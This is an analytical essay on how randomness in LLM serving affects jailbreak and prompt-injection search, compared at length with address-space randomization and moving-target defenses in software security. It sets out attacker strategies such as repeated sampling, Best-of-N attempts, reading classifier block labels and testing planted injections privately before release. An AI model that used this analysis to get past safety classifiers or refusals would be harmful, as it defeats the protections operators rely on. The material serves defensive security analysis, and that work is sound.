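# Does Randomness in Model Serving Make Adversarial Search Harder or Easier?

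## Where randomness enters a model's answer, and what an attacker searches for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next piece is. Companies run these models as online services that answer requests from people and other programs. Developers train the models to decline some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and add further checks around them. People who want the prohibited answers look for inputs that get past these safeguards, and security researchers do the same to find the weaknesses first.

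This search is unusual because the service picks its words partly at random, so two identical requests will often get different answers. An operator can also randomize the hidden instructions, the choice of model or the safety checks. In other parts of computer security, engineers add randomness to make attacks harder. Whether it has that effect on a language model depends on where the randomness enters and what the attacker needs.

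### One request, step by step

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, sorts the sources of variation by layer. A single request to a service passes through these same layers.

The service first assembles the model's input. It puts a system prompt before the user's message. The system prompt contains the operator's instructions on the model's role, limits and tools, and users normally do not see it. The input may also include earlier conversation and retrieved documents, with markers to separate the operator's text from everyone else's. An operator could randomize any of these parts, for example by picking one of ten wordings of the system prompt or generating a new nonsense string as the marker. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the second model call then does not repeat the first under the same conditions, even if the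 user typed the same words.

The service also has to choose which model will answer. The name a customer types may be an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, describes "gpt-5.6" as an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. That route is fixed, but an operator could instead route each request to one of several variants at random. The model can also change partway through a request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), customers of Claude Fable 5 can opt in to a fallback that re-runs a refused request on another model.

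The refusals that trigger this fallback come from a safety check, usually a classifier separate from the model. On Claude Fable 5, the classifiers run on the request and again while the model generates its response. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a biology classifier alongside a cybersecurity one, and a declined request comes back with a label for the policy area. Since Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals, an attacker can also learn something from the label about which layer stopped the attempt. The operator could randomize which classifier runs, whether to pay for a slower second check, and how suspicious a request must look before the service blocks it.

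A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The same weights, input and numerical conditions produce the same scores every time, though numerical conditions on shared hardware drift a little, which causes some unintended variation. The deliberate randomness comes in the next step, when the service uses the scores to choose a token.

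An agent, a model that can use tools and act on the results, goes through this sequence many times for one task. Web pages and databases change between runs, and a different word early on can lead to a different search query or file. Hydari and Iqbal therefore treat the agent's whole trajectory, rather than a single model call, as the thing that varies.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and seeds

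Temperature is a number *T*, greater than zero, that controls how strongly the choice favors high-scoring tokens. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take a request that a model usually declines, and suppose that only three tokens could open the reply: "Sorry", "Could" (the start of a clarifying question) and "Sure". Give them the invented scores 3, 1 and 0. The formula then yields these probabilities:

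| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Could" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

The scores are identical in all three rows. A higher temperature flattens the distribution and a lower one sharpens it.

Sampling means drawing one token according to these probabilities. The computer lays them end to end between 0 and 1, generates a random number in that range and takes the token whose stretch contains it. At temperature 1, a draw of 0.50 lands on "Sorry" and a draw of 0.97 on "Sure". The service appends the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. An attacker's chance of success depends on the whole answer, so it is not the 4.2% in the table, since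 an answer that opens with "Sure" may still turn into a refusal a sentence later.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time instead of drawing one at random. The formula approaches this behavior as *T* falls toward zero. At exactly zero it would divide by zero, so services that accept "temperature 0" treat it as a special case and use greedy or nearly greedy decoding. In the example, a greedy decoder opens with "Sorry" every time the attacker sends the same input, so the attacker has to change the input to get a different opening.

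At any temperature above zero, by contrast, every token keeps some positive probability, however absurd it would be in context. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes this as a drawback of using temperature alone. Operators therefore usually exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold, typically between 0.9 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, "Sorry" and "Could" already add up to 95.8%, so "Sure" is excluded. At temperature 2 the same pair reaches only 86.0%, so "Sure" stays in. Whether an outcome has a small probability or none matters far more to somebody who can try ten thousand times than to somebody who tries once.

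The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output depends only on a starting value called the seed. The same seed gives the same draws and, if everything else matches, the same answer. OpenAI has documented a seed parameter that makes outputs "mostly deterministic" and a fingerprint that changes when the company alters the model's weights or the infrastructure behind it.

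Users have less control over temperature than they once did. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 5 sets a non-default temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that gpt-5-nano accepted only the default of 1. An attacker on such a service cannot raise the temperature to get more varied answers or switch sampling off to get repeatable ones.

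### Searching for an input that works

A jailbreak is an input, usually sent by the user, that gets a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) attributes to combining trusted and untrusted text in one input. In direct injection, a user's message overrides the operator's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker's instructions are in a web page, email or document that an agent fetches, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. In a survey of 116 jailbreak attacks, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy, so text that only diverts an agent from one permitted task to another does not qualify.

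Most of the research assumes black-box access, meaning the attacker can send text and read the reply but cannot see the model's weights, gradients or token scores. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) focuses on this case because a technique that works with so little access also works with more. The attacker's queries are also limited. In the formal set-up of *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026), the attacker has a fixed number of queries, a second language model that drafts and rewrites the inputs, and an evaluator that scores each reply. The attacker writes an input, sends it, scores the reply, revises the input and repeats. A cruder attacker skips the revision and repeatedly sends the same request or small variations of it.

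Each request sent in this way is one attempt. The per-attempt success rate, *p*, is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Success within *N* attempts, or ASR@N (ASR stands for attack success rate), is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. Much of the disagreement about randomness arises because some writers mean *p* and others mean ASR@N.

Both numbers depend on what counts as a success. In large experiments, a judge, generally another language model, reads each answer and marks it harmful or harmless. The standard varies between papers. Mia and colleagues count a jailbreak only when the answer gives meaningful help, such as specific methods or working guidance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) judges answers by whether the model complied, so instructions that would fail in practice can still count as harmful. Success rates from different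 papers are therefore not directly comparable.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judges also make many mistakes in the cases that matter here. The researchers attacked four open-weight models and collected 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, but human labelers agreed about only 1,437 of them. Four other judges then rated a selection of these answers, half of them truly harmful, and on average did little better than guessing. One judge was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model. The test was hard because it left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of judges in general. But making many attempts is a good way for an attacker to find these hard cases. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred, and its errors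 are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack, which sends many random variations of a request and keeps the first success, ranked highest by the judge's verdicts and lowest after a correction for false alarms.

### Two attackers with different needs

The first kind of attacker works in private, using one or more accounts, and wants a single harmful answer, such as a piece of malicious code. If the model refuses ninety-nine times and complies on the hundredth, the attacker can still read, copy and use that reply. Only the best result matters, apart from the time and money spent on failed attempts and the risk of a ban.

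The second kind needs an attack to work in somebody else's session. The attacker plants instructions in a web page and waits for a stranger's agent to read it. Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, define this situation strictly. The attacker prepares the text in advance and controls only one piece of the content the agent will see. The agent runs once, and the attacker gets no feedback from that run to improve the text. The definition still assumes that the attacker knows the user's instruction beforehand, which the author of a real web page would often have to guess.

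The distinction between these two attackers is different from the distinction between jailbreaks and injections. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), the indirect attacker publishes content, and uses a discovery phase to try out versions and learn from the responses. An attacker can run these tests on a private account, failing as often as the budget allows, before publishing the text. Randomness might disrupt this plan if it changes between testing and delivery, but not if it stays the same.

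If planted text works in 2% of sessions, the owner of any one session faces a 2% risk, while an attacker whose page reaches 10,000 agents can expect about 200 victims. The average success rate across sessions matters most to this attacker, because a lucky draw in one session doesn't affect the others. The private attacker, by contrast, can keep drawing until one attempt succeeds.

### More chances, or more to guess

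Randomness should help a private attacker, because every new draw is another chance to succeed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, measured this effect in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. Its staff ran injection attacks for five malicious tasks against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single try to 80% when staff tried each attack 25 times.

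The model is old, but the result suggests that some attacks were much more likely to succeed than others. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each try, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. Some attacks must therefore have failed again and again. Repetition helps when the model sometimes complies and sometimes refuses, but does little when it reliably refuses. CAISI also adds the condition that the attacker can try many times "without incurring significant costs".

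Conversely, one might expect randomness to hide something the attacker must know. Operating systems load programs at unpredictable memory addresses so that exploits relying on a particular address tend to fail. A model's operator could similarly randomize the marker that separates trusted from untrusted text. If an attack has to reproduce the marker, and the operator draws it from 2ⁿ equally likely values, the marker is a secret with *n* bits of entropy. With 20 bits, an attacker who can include only one guess in a planted instruction has about one chance in a million of matching the marker.

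Sampling offers no such protection, because an attacker doesn't need to know the random number behind a token to benefit when that token is "Sure". Random system prompts, markers and model variants could in principle work as secrets, but only against attacks that depend on them. A processor sent to the wrong address will not run the attacker's code, but a language model can respond in much the same way to many different wordings, so an input that works under one system prompt may also work under others.

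## What address randomization achieved in software security

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) has the longest track record of any defense that hides something from attackers by choosing it at random. Operating systems have used it since the early 2000s, and researchers have broken, repaired and measured it ever since. They have learned how large a secret has to be, whether changing it repeatedly helps, and what happens when an attacker can guess it in pieces.

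### How an exploit depends on an address

Many memory exploits start with a buffer overflow. A program reserves a fixed stretch of memory for incoming data, then copies in a longer message without checking the length. The excess overwrites the memory that follows, which often includes a return address, the location where the processor continues when the current function ends. An attacker who controls the return address decides what the program does next.

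In early attacks, the new return address pointed to machine code that the attacker had included in the message. Operating systems countered this by ensuring that no region of memory was both writable and executable. Attackers then pointed the return address at code that was already in memory, usually in libc, the standard library that every Unix program loads. Libc's system() function runs any command. Without randomization, libc is in the same place on every machine with the same software, so an exploit developed on one machine works on all the others.

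Address space layout randomization (ASLR) shifts whole regions of memory by a random offset when a program starts. The first implementation was PaX, a security patch for Linux. PaX's design document claims only that exploits relying on known addresses will "fail with a quantifiable probability", and that failures will usually be detectable because a wrong address tends to crash the program.

On the 32-bit computers of the time, PaX could randomize only part of an address. Memory comes in pages of 4,096 bytes, which fixes the last 12 bits of a library's address. PaX also kept the first 4 bits fixed so that programs could still reserve large blocks of memory. The remaining 16 bits gave the libraries 65,536 possible positions.

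### Guessing 16 bits in 216 seconds

Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* that 16 bits of randomness were too few. They attacked an Apache web server running on Linux with PaX, after adding a buffer overflow modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle module. A conventional exploit would have needed both a stack address and a libc address, which total 40 bits if the attacker must guess them at once. But the stack already held a pointer to the researchers' own data that they could use, so they had to guess only the 16-bit offset of libc.

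Each probe overwrote the return address with a guess at the location of usleep(), a libc function that pauses a program. If the guess was wrong, the process handling the connection crashed and the connection closed immediately. Apache then started a new process with the same memory layout, and the attacker could guess again. If the guess was right, the connection hung for 16 seconds. The attacker could then use the location of usleep() to calculate the address of every other function in libc, and a second overflow called system() to take control.

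In ten trials, the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. Without ASLR, the exploit needed only one message, so randomization delayed the attacker by a few minutes.

### Why a new secret after every guess at most doubles the work

Since Apache's new processes kept the old layout, the attacker could rule out every wrong guess. Choosing a new layout after each probe would be an obvious remedy, and Shacham and colleagues calculated how much it would help.

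Let *M* = 2ⁿ be the number of equally likely layouts. With a fixed draw, where the system chooses a layout once and keeps it, the attacker tries each value in turn. The probability that the search succeeds on exactly the *t*-th probe is the probability that the first *t* − 1 fail, multiplied by the probability that the next one succeeds:

(M − 1)/M × (M − 2)/(M − 1) × … × (M − t + 1)/(M − t + 2) × 1/(M − t + 1) = 1/M

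Everything cancels except 1/*M*, so the right value is equally likely to come up at any point in the search. The average number of probes is (*M* + 1)/2, or about 32,768 for 16 bits.

If the system re-randomizes addresses before every probe, each guess has a 1/*M* chance of success regardless of earlier guesses, so an attacker needs *M* probes on average, or 65,536. This is 2*M*/(*M* + 1) times the average for a fixed layout, which is always less than twice as many. Re-randomizing as often as possible is therefore worth at most one extra bit of entropy.

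The gain from fresh draws is small because a wrong guess rules out only one layout in 65,536, and redrawing makes that layout possible again. Fresh draws do remove the attacker's guarantee of success. A search against a fixed layout must succeed by the 65,536th probe, whereas one against changing layouts still has a 37% chance of having failed by then.

A larger secret helps far more, since every added bit doubles the work. Shacham and colleagues estimated that a 32-bit system could randomize at most 20 bits, and they expected 64-bit machines to offer at least 40. At the pace of their attack, guessing a fixed 20-bit offset would take about an hour on average. A 40-bit offset would take 115 years on average and about 110 terabytes of traffic. They ruled out the 40-bit attack because someone would almost certainly notice it.

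### Five kinds of attack on a moving target

The factor of two applies to an attacker who guesses the whole secret at once. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) extended the analysis to other strategies. A moving-target defense repeatedly changes a system's configuration so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date.

In this model, the defender picks a secret key *k* and runs a version of the service transformed according to *k*. The transformed service handles ordinary inputs as before, but an exploit written for the original service fails. The attacker has to learn enough about *k* to adapt the exploit, then launch it before the key changes. Replacing the key helps only if the attacker depends on knowing it and needs time to learn it.

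| Attack | How it works | Benefit of changing the key |
|---|---|---|
| Circumvention | Uses a weakness that the randomization does not affect | None |
| Deputy | Gets the program itself to apply the secret transformation to the attacker's data | None |
| Brute force and entropy reduction | Guesses the key, or finds an exploit that works for many keys | At most doubles the expected time |
| Probing | Obtains the key through a leak, then attacks | May stop the attack if the key changes very often |
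| Incremental | Learns the key piece by piece over many probes | Potentially large |

An attacker can circumvent address randomization simply by attacking at another level. For example, moving a web server's code around in memory doesn't stop an attacker from sending malicious commands to its database.

Entropy reduction lets an attacker guess a large secret as easily as a smaller one. An attacker can put 127 do-nothing instructions in front of the malicious code, so that a jump to any of 128 positions succeeds, which cuts the effective entropy by up to 7 bits. *The Illusion of Randomness* (Binosi, Barzasi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more drastic reduction using Looney Tunables, a 2023 Linux flaw. Hitting one exact address would have taken about 24 million guesses on average. By filling as much memory as possible with copies of the same text, an attacker could raise the chance to 1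 in 4,096 per try, enough to succeed in about 14 seconds at 300 tries per second. A jailbreak that works under many system prompts similarly reduces the effective entropy of prompt randomization.

In a probing attack, a single leak can reveal the whole key. Software can then build the exploit automatically, so the defender has only about two network round trips to change the key. Evans and colleagues considered changing it that quickly too much overhead for most services.

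### Guessing a key one byte at a time

Evans and colleagues thought moving targets were most promising against incremental attacks. Their example comes from instruction set randomization, which scrambles a program's machine code with a secret key so that injected code turns into nonsense. If the key is four bytes long, an attacker who has to guess all four together faces 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. But if the server's behavior reveals when a single byte is right, the attacker can find the bytes one at a time. Each byte takes at most 256 probes, so finding the whole key takes at most 1,024 probes, and 514 on average.

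Now suppose that the defender changes the key after every *m* probes. The attacker has to find all four bytes within one such window or start again. For windows of up to 256 probes, the formula in the paper reduces to

P(m) = C(m, 4) / 256⁴

where C(*m*, 4) is the number of ways to place four correct guesses among *m* probes. The table applies it to the four rates that Evans and colleagues plotted. The last column assumes 150 probes per second, roughly the pace of the Apache attack.

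| Key changes after | Success within 1,024 probes | Average probes needed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 514 | 3 seconds |
| 100 probes | 0.9% | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| 50 probes | 0.1% | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| 25 probes | 0.01% | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| 4 probes | 0.000006% | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Changing the key every 100 probes multiplies the attacker's work by about 200, far more than the factor of two for brute force. But the attack was so fast to begin with that it still takes only minutes, and Evans and colleagues judged changes every 50 or 100 probes ineffective. The defense becomes strong only when the key changes every few probes, leaving the attacker hardly any time to build on a correct guess. Evans and colleagues report that a system could replace such keys every 100 milliseconds, reducing performance by 14% on average. At 150 probes per second,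 that would allow about 15 probes per key and hold off the attacker for three or four days.

Incremental attacks also threaten the stack canary, a common defense in which a program places a secret value near the return address and checks it to detect an overflow. The thesis *Cyber security protection techniques to mitigate memory errors exploitation* describes a "byte-for-byte" attack on stack canaries and proposes a modification, RenewSSP, that prevents brute-force attacks with negligible overhead.

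Another remedy is to combine defenses so that the attacker cannot test them separately. Evans and colleagues consider a program with 24 bits of address randomization and an instruction key that an attacker can guess one byte at a time. If a wrong address and a wrong key byte cause the same crash, the attacker must guess both correctly at the same time, which means guessing 32 bits together instead of 24 and then 8.

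### Variants that check one another

Randomization can also detect attacks without relying on a secret. In *N-Variant Systems* (2006), Cox, Evans and colleagues proposed running several variants of a program side by side. Every variant receives the same input, and a monitor compares what they do. The variants should behave identically on ordinary inputs, so the monitor treats any disagreement as a sign of an attack.

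In the simplest design, two variants use memory addresses that don't overlap. For example, all valid addresses might begin with 0 in one variant and with 1 in the other. An absolute address in an exploit can be valid in only one variant, and the same input crashes the other. The monitor compares the variants' requests to the operating system before carrying them out, so it can stop the attack before the compromised variant sends any output. Even an attacker who knows everything about both variants has no single address that works in both. The guarantee covers only attacks that use absolute addresses. An attack that relies on the distance between two objects in memory can succeed in both variants at once.

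Running two variants of Apache raised response time by 17.6% on a lightly loaded server and cut throughput by 48% on a fully loaded one, because the server had to do every computation twice. The design also requires the variants to agree on harmless inputs. In an early prototype, a timestamp on a web page could cause a false alarm. Cox and colleagues removed most such differences by giving both variants the same results from the operating system, although differences in timing could still cause trouble. Agreement would be much harder to achieve with language models that sample their words, because two harmless answers to the same question rarely match.

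### The dispute over crash watchers

The attack on Apache caused thousands of crashes, which should have been easy to detect. PaX's developers recommended combining ASLR with a program that detects crashes and reacts to them, although PaX did not include one. Shacham and colleagues called such a program a watcher and argued that it could not work. A human administrator would have less than four minutes to respond. If the watcher shut the server down automatically, anyone who could crash the server could also keep it offline. They cited an estimate that downtime cost Amazon about $180,000 an hour. If the watcher reacted only to ten or more crashes a minute, an attacker could continue at nine. Blocking the attacker's network address would fail against someone with thousands of hijacked computers.

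In a reply reposted by Eren (2004), Brad Spengler of grsecurity, a security project that builds on PaX, asked whether an hour of downtime was worse for Amazon than 100,000 stolen credit card numbers. He argued that a sensible watcher would react to fewer than five crashes over a long period. The attacker also risked losing the value of a secret exploit, because PaX could save the contents of memory after a failed attempt, and an analyst could then find and fix the flaw. Spengler also objected that the researchers had attacked over a fast local network, against a server that allowed 150 simultaneous connections.

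Grsecurity reportedly made a program wait about 30 seconds after a crash before starting new processes. Ben Pfaff, one of Shacham's co-authors, conceded that this was acceptable for sites that could tolerate the interruption, and described it as a trade-off that each site had to evaluate for itself (Pfaff, 2005).

Cloppert (2006), in *Address Space Randomization*, then tested a simple 58-line script that read PaX's log and blocked the network address behind an attack. Over ten tests, it took an average of 0.54 seconds to block the address. Cloppert calculated that an attacker could make about 17 guesses in that time over a typical business connection of the day, or 1,145 over a local network, out of 65,536 possibilities. He conceded that a large coordinated attack could do better. At 17 guesses each, about 1,900 network addresses would provide the 32,768 guesses needed on average. Blocking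 by address therefore stops an attacker with a few machines, but not one with a large network of them.

Later designs mostly slowed attackers down instead of shutting them out. Groß (2021) found that on iOS 14, each crash of certain iMessage services doubled the delay before they restarted, up to about 20 minutes. An exploit that depended on repeated crashes would now take several hours to half a day instead of a few minutes. Edge (2021) reported on Brute, a proposed Linux module that would detect the repeated crashes typical of brute-force attacks. Its developer, Wood (2020), acknowledged that an attacker could avoid detection by causing no more than one crash every 30 seconds.

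Shacham and colleagues were right that a patient attacker can get past a watcher, but whether this matters depends on the size of the secret. At one probe every 30 seconds, an attacker needs 11 days on average to guess a fixed 16-bit secret and about 250 years to guess a fixed 29-bit one. With enough entropy, the watcher only has to limit how fast the attacker can probe.

### How much entropy real systems have

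The 64-bit machines that Shacham and colleagues hoped for are now standard, but they provide less entropy than expected. Binosi and colleagues ran a test program millions of times on Linux and Windows, recorded where objects landed in memory, and estimated the entropy from the results. They did the same on macOS with fewer samples, and restarted the Windows and Mac machines thousands of times to measure anything that moves only at startup. An ordinary program on an Intel machine could have at most 35 bits. The regions that attackers most often need had fewer:

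| System | Main program | Shared libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04, Linux kernel 6.4.9 | 28.8 bits | 28.9 bits, or 19.0 for those over 2 MB |
| Windows 11 | 17.0 bits | 19.0 bits |
| macOS Ventura on an M1 chip | 11.6 bits | 15.6 bits |

Large Linux libraries, including libc, have 19 bits of randomness because of a performance improvement. Since version 5.18, the kernel has placed these libraries at multiples of 2 megabytes, which leaves far fewer possible positions and makes an attacker's guess several hundred times more likely to succeed.

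To test their estimate, Binosi and colleagues exploited an old flaw in sudo, a Linux program that runs commands with administrator rights. Linux picks a new memory layout every time a program starts, so each try was an independent guess, and the expected number of tries was 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Over 500 runs, the attack took an average of 555,765 tries and 33 minutes. With eight copies running in parallel, the first succeeded after about four minutes. The attacker already had an account on the machine, and nothing limited the rate of failed tries.

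Leaked addresses can be just as damaging as too little randomness. On Linux, the positions of the main program and its heap, the area for data created while it runs, each have 28.8 bits of entropy. At 300 tries per second, guessing the program's position would take 18 days on average. But the kernel places the heap at a limited random distance from the program, so an attacker who learns the heap's address has only 13 bits left to guess, which takes 27 seconds.

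### When randomization worked

ASLR is unusual among moving-target defenses in having become standard. Hamlet and Lamb (2016), in *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, found that more than a decade of research had produced few others in wide use. They suspect that many of them disrupted legitimate users and administrators as well as attackers. Where ASLR held up, four conditions were in place:

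- The attack needs the secret. Hamlet and Lamb describe ASLR and non-executable memory as weak separately and strong together. Without non-executable memory, attackers can inject their own code, and without ASLR they can reuse code at known addresses.
- The secret is large compared with the number of guesses the attacker can afford. What counts is the entropy that remains after the attacker has found inputs that work for many values at once. Changing a small secret more often does not make up for its size, a limit that also applies to the choice between fixed and fresh draws in serving a model.
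- The secret does not leak piecemeal. If each correct piece produces a visible sign, the work adds up instead of multiplying, and only very frequent changes help.
- Wrong guesses are visible or costly. A healthy server seldom crashes, so a handful of crashes is suspicious. Refusals from a language model are a weaker warning, because people with harmless questions get them too.

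## How the timing of random choices changes the attacker's odds

An operator who randomizes part of a service must decide how long each random choice lasts. The service can pick a new system prompt or model variant for every request, or keep one for a session, an account or a day. An attacker's odds can differ greatly between these schedules, even when the average attempt is equally likely to succeed under each.

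### Repeating one input

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose a service chooses among ten equally likely variants, and an attacker has one input that always works on one variant and never on the other nine. The attacker cannot see which variant is answering. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success under any schedule. With fresh draws, each later attempt also has a 10% chance, so the chance of at least one success reaches 65% after 10 attempts and 90% after 22. With a fixed draw, every attempt meets the same variant, so the chance of at least one success stays at 10% however many times the attacker tries.

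Fresh draws never do worse than a fixed draw for an attacker who repeats one input. Let *p*ᵥ be the input's success rate on variant *v*, and *p* the average of these rates. The attacker's chances within *N* attempts are then:

- Fresh draws: 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ
- Fixed draw: 1 − the average of (1 − pᵥ)ᴺ over the variants

The function (1 − *p*)ᴺ is convex, meaning its graph curves upward, so its average over several points is at least as large as its value at the average point. In the example with *N* = 2, nine variants contribute 1 and one contributes 0, so the average of (1 − *p*ᵥ)² is 0.9, while (1 − 0.1)² is 0.81. These are probabilities of failure, so the attacker fails more often under the fixed draw. The two schedules give the same odds only for a single attempt or when the input works equally well on every variant.

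The gap shrinks if sampling gives the attacker some chance on every variant. Suppose the input works 55% of the time on one variant and 5% of the time on each of the others, so the average is still 10%. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 46% under a fixed draw and 65% under fresh draws. After 100 attempts, both exceed 99%. A fixed draw gives lasting protection only if the input fails practically every time on most variants.

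### An attacker with an input for every variant

Now suppose the attacker has ten inputs, each of which works on a different variant. If the variant is drawn once and stays fixed, the attacker can try the inputs in turn and will succeed by the tenth attempt, after 5.5 attempts on average. If the variant is redrawn for each attempt, every input has a 10% chance of working each time, so the average rises to 10. Re-randomizing memory addresses gives the defender the same less-than-twofold gain.

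| Attempts | One input, fixed draw | Ten inputs, fixed draw | One or ten inputs, fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% | 65% |
| 22 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

Fresh draws help an attacker with one input but hurt an attacker with ten, because the two learn different things from a failure under a fixed draw. The attacker with one input learns that every repeat will fail too. The attacker with ten learns that one variant doesn't work, so the chance of success on the next attempt rises from 1/10 to 1/9, then to 1/8, and so on. Under fresh draws, a failure doesn't rule out any input, so the first attacker can still succeed by repeating the same one, and the second can no longer improve the odds by eliminating variants.

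Many real attackers will be somewhere in between. With a fixed draw, an attacker who has inputs for six of the ten variants has a 60% chance of success after six attempts, and further attempts don't raise it. With fresh draws, the same attacker's chance is 47% after six attempts but passes 60% at the ninth. A fixed draw is therefore better for the defender against attackers with few working inputs and plenty of attempts, and fresh draws are better against those with many inputs but time for only a few attempts.

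### Measurements on image classifiers

The figures so far are calculations for a hypothetical service. Researchers have measured both effects in image classifiers, where an attack is a slightly altered picture that the classifier mislabels.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the advantage of repetition the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. They tested randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. For the deterministic version, they reset the random seed before each prediction so that every image always received the same noise. To calculate the effect of repeated attempts, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and estimated how often the vote would be wrong. The randomized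 version was less robust at every number of copies they tried, including the 100 that the defense's inventors used. Its accuracy kept falling with more attempts, while the deterministic version's stayed constant. That constant accuracy is an average over images, and the deterministic version will mislabel some of them on every attempt because the fixed noise happens to produce the wrong vote.

The same researchers also ran attacks that used full knowledge of the classifier to fit the altered image to the defense. A fixed draw weakened one defense, DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to clean it up. DiffPure classified 88% of attacked images correctly with fresh noise but only 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised this to 83%, and three patterns did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of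 the protection comes from the cleaning step. Fixing the noise still lowered accuracy substantially, by 21 points, presumably because the attack could tailor its image to one known pattern.

Smoothing largely avoids this loss because it averages over several patterns. With about five or more noisy copies, the deterministic and randomized versions were about equally robust to the tailored attack. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical version of this remedy, which chooses a set of random draws in advance and uses all of them for every input. With high probability, the resulting deterministic classifier performs nearly as well under attack as the random one, and the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options open to the adversary. For a language model, averaging over several variants would require several model calls per request, and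 there is no obvious way to average written answers.

### What moves, when and how

Research on moving-target defense has a vocabulary for these choices. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, describe any such defense by three components:

- *C*, the set of configurations among which the system moves (what to move)
- *T*, the timing function that determines when it moves (when to move)
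- *M*, the movement function that picks the next configuration from the history of earlier ones (how to move)

In the example, *C* contains the ten variants, *T* distinguishes fixed from fresh draws, and *M* is a uniform random choice.

The choice of *C* limits what the other two can achieve, because no schedule would stop an input that worked on all ten variants. Sengupta and colleagues report that moving works better when the configurations do not share vulnerabilities, which researchers have found for both networks and ensembles of neural networks.

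How often a system should move depends on the attacker's speed. In one experiment in the survey, a network that changed operating systems every 300 seconds held up well against human experts but less well against automated attacks. Some systems move in response to events, such as a detected attack, instead of at regular intervals. This can backfire against an attacker who repeats one input. A service that picks a new variant after every refusal gives that attacker another chance each time, whereas one that keeps the variant that refused leaves the attacker's chance at 10%.

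Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, found that the value of moving also depends on how long the attacker needs to stay in control. They ran an application that migrated at random among up to five operating systems, spending 40 to 60 seconds on each. Their exploits worked on three of the five. Adding more systems made the attacker more likely to succeed when the attack needed one to two minutes of uninterrupted control, but less likely when it needed more than two. They explain this with two limiting cases. An attacker who needs control only for a moment wins if any system is vulnerable, while one who needs it for a long time wins only if all of them are.

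Someone who wants one harmful answer needs the attack to work on only one model call, but hijacking an agent may require it to work on several in a row. If it must work on three, the input in the ten-variant example has a 10% chance of success when one variant is drawn for the whole session, but only a 0.1% chance when a new variant is drawn for each call. In the second case, the attacker would need 106 tries at the whole sequence to have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once.

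Even small changes to *M* affect these two attackers differently. Okhravi and colleagues never let the application run on the same system twice in a row, which makes long runs on vulnerable systems rarer. With the ten variants, this rule helps the attacker who needs a single success, because the variant that just refused cannot come up next. The chance of success on the next attempt is therefore 1/9, and the chance of success within ten attempts rises from 65% to 69%.

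A defense that changes at random can be worse than a fixed one if it changes too slowly. *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense* (2020) simulated an attacker moving through a network whose intrusion detectors changed places at random. Frequent changes lowered the attacker's success rate, but the least frequent changes tested raised it above the level with no changes, because a move sometimes removed a detector that was blocking the attacker. The effect depended on where the attacker and the detectors started.

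### New accounts as new draws

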